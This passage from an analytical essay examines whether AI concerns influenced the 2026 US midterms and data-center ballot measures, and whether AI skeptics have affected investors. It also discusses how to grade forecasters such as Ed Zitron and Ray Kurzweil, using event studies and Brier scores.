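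Both numbers can be accurate, because the polls probably asked different questions. A voter who considers six issues important can call each a major factor but can name only one as the main reason for their vote. The 56% is the share of people willing to say that AI mattered to them. The 1% is closer to the share whose vote depended on it, though it misses people for whom AI was part of a larger worry about prices or corruption. When asked in the Cygnal poll which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

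Journalists can support nearly any account with these figures. Hashim concluded that AI did not decide most votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and tech. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) makes a similar case about data centers. Trahan reads the result as a mandate for rules in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), and she has an obvious interest in doing so because she needs support for her bill.

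Newsweek tried to connect the results to lawmakers' positions. It rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), using votes and public statements on policy, and reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters. It didn't report how many of the Republicans who won were boosters. If 80% of all House Republicans had booster ratings, 15 chosen at random would include at least 13 boosters about 40% of the time. Newsweek also reported that two of five defeated Republican senators had booster ratings, but gave the share as 60% instead of 40%. It seems to have reached the higher figure by counting Graham as a booster because of her donors.

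Local ballot measures are better evidence because each concerns one issue and has no party label. Voters sided against data centers on 40 of 41 measures, approving 27 that restricted or opposed construction and rejecting 13 that would have supported it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said there was little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. A result this lopsided is hard to dismiss, even though the 41 places were not a random sample, since measures tend to appear where people are already angry.

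It is less clear who can take credit. People objected to higher electricity bills, water use and buildings that one focus group called "soulless". None of the three camps focuses mainly on these issues. Persily thought executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had added to the anxiety. If so, their visibility had an effect. A researcher could test this by asking voters in those places what they had heard about AI and from whom, ideally before the vote.

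For a cleaner test of campaign advertising, a group could send leaflets about AI risk to randomly chosen precincts and compare the results with the rest. Researchers could also compare voters in the same district who see different ads because they live on opposite sides of a border between television markets. If a candidate did better on the side with the ads, and had not done so in earlier elections, the ads probably helped. Either test would measure the effect of paid messages, but not whether years of interviews and articles had prepared people to accept them.

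### Have skeptics changed what investors do?

Skeptics have had a large audience for years, but companies have kept spending on AI. Ed Zitron may be the clearest case of visibility with little measurable effect. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu calls him the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu has seen. Zitron has long argued that the AI business cannot last, but OpenAI has since raised much more money, and the AI coding company Cursor, which he thought had no realistic buyer, has sold for $60 billion. Nvidia has also reported record earnings, which depend on other companies buying chips for new data centers.

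Skeptics may still have influenced investors. Spending might have grown even faster without them, and some funds may have sold their AI shares after reading Zitron or Marcus. Most of Zitron's readers don't decide how much Microsoft spends on data centers, so a better test would look at the people who do. Researchers could check whether executives and analysts bring up skeptics' arguments on quarterly earnings calls, and whether companies where this happens then spend less than similar companies where it doesn't.

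For share prices, economists use event studies. They use the whole market's movement on a given day to estimate how much a share would have moved without the event, and treat the difference from its actual movement as a possible effect of the event. Suppose an AI company's shares fall 3% on the day a skeptic publishes a widely read essay, while the market falls 1%. If the shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market, the unexplained part is −3% − (1.5 × −1%), or −1.5%. If the unexplained part is typically around 2% on ordinary days, this fall is not evidence that the essay had an effect. Averaging over 50 such essays would reduce the noise to about 0.3%, provided the researcher chose the essays without looking at the share prices.

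The midterms produced a much bigger reaction. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell sharply on fears that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs had warned of temporary bans that could affect about 45% of planned expansion in US capacity. Skeptics would be wrong to cite the fall as agreement with them, because investors were reacting to a possible limit on construction and could do so while believing that AI works extremely well.

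Some critics claim that risk advocates' warnings attract investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the interest and investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. In that case, warnings and investment would rise together even if the warnings had no effect on investment. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to find warnings that spread for reasons unrelated to any new product and check whether investment followed.

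### Visibility and accuracy

Being widely heard doesn't show that someone is right. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. In the first half of 2026, revenue grew by 30% at Meta, 23% at Google's parent company and 18% at Microsoft, according to Luu's figures. Zitron also said Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so absurd that someone should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. Luu found Zitron generally wrong in both predictions and reasoning. However, Luu had ChatGPT suggest the predictions, graded them alone, and expects the post to contain errors. Luu still threw out claims that couldn't be tested, and defended Zitron against one popular charge by pointing out that Zitron had predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money.

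Boosters can also be famous despite being just as wrong. Some admirers of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting extremely fast technological progress, cite an accuracy of 86% for his forecasts, but Luu graded the same forecasts and got 7%. The gap partly reflects how generously each grader reads vague wording, so anyone who scores predictions should publish the grading rules along with the score.

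The best-known risk advocates are harder to grade because it is too early to check their main prediction. Coxon warned that humans might not be here in five years, which their survival would not disprove. A forecast with a probability is easier to assess, at least as part of a larger set. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. Someone who gives 60% to an event that never happens scores 0.36, while someone who gives it 99% scores 0.98.

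Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who argues that clear, extreme positions attract a following, and that the attention makes the people who hold them more extreme. If he is right, the most visible members of every camp would be more confident than their records justify. Zitron and Kurzweil fit that pattern, but Luu picked them because they were famous, so their records can't show whether little-known forecasters do better. To find out, a researcher would have to draw both well-known and little-known forecasters at random from each camp and grade their predictions without seeing the names.
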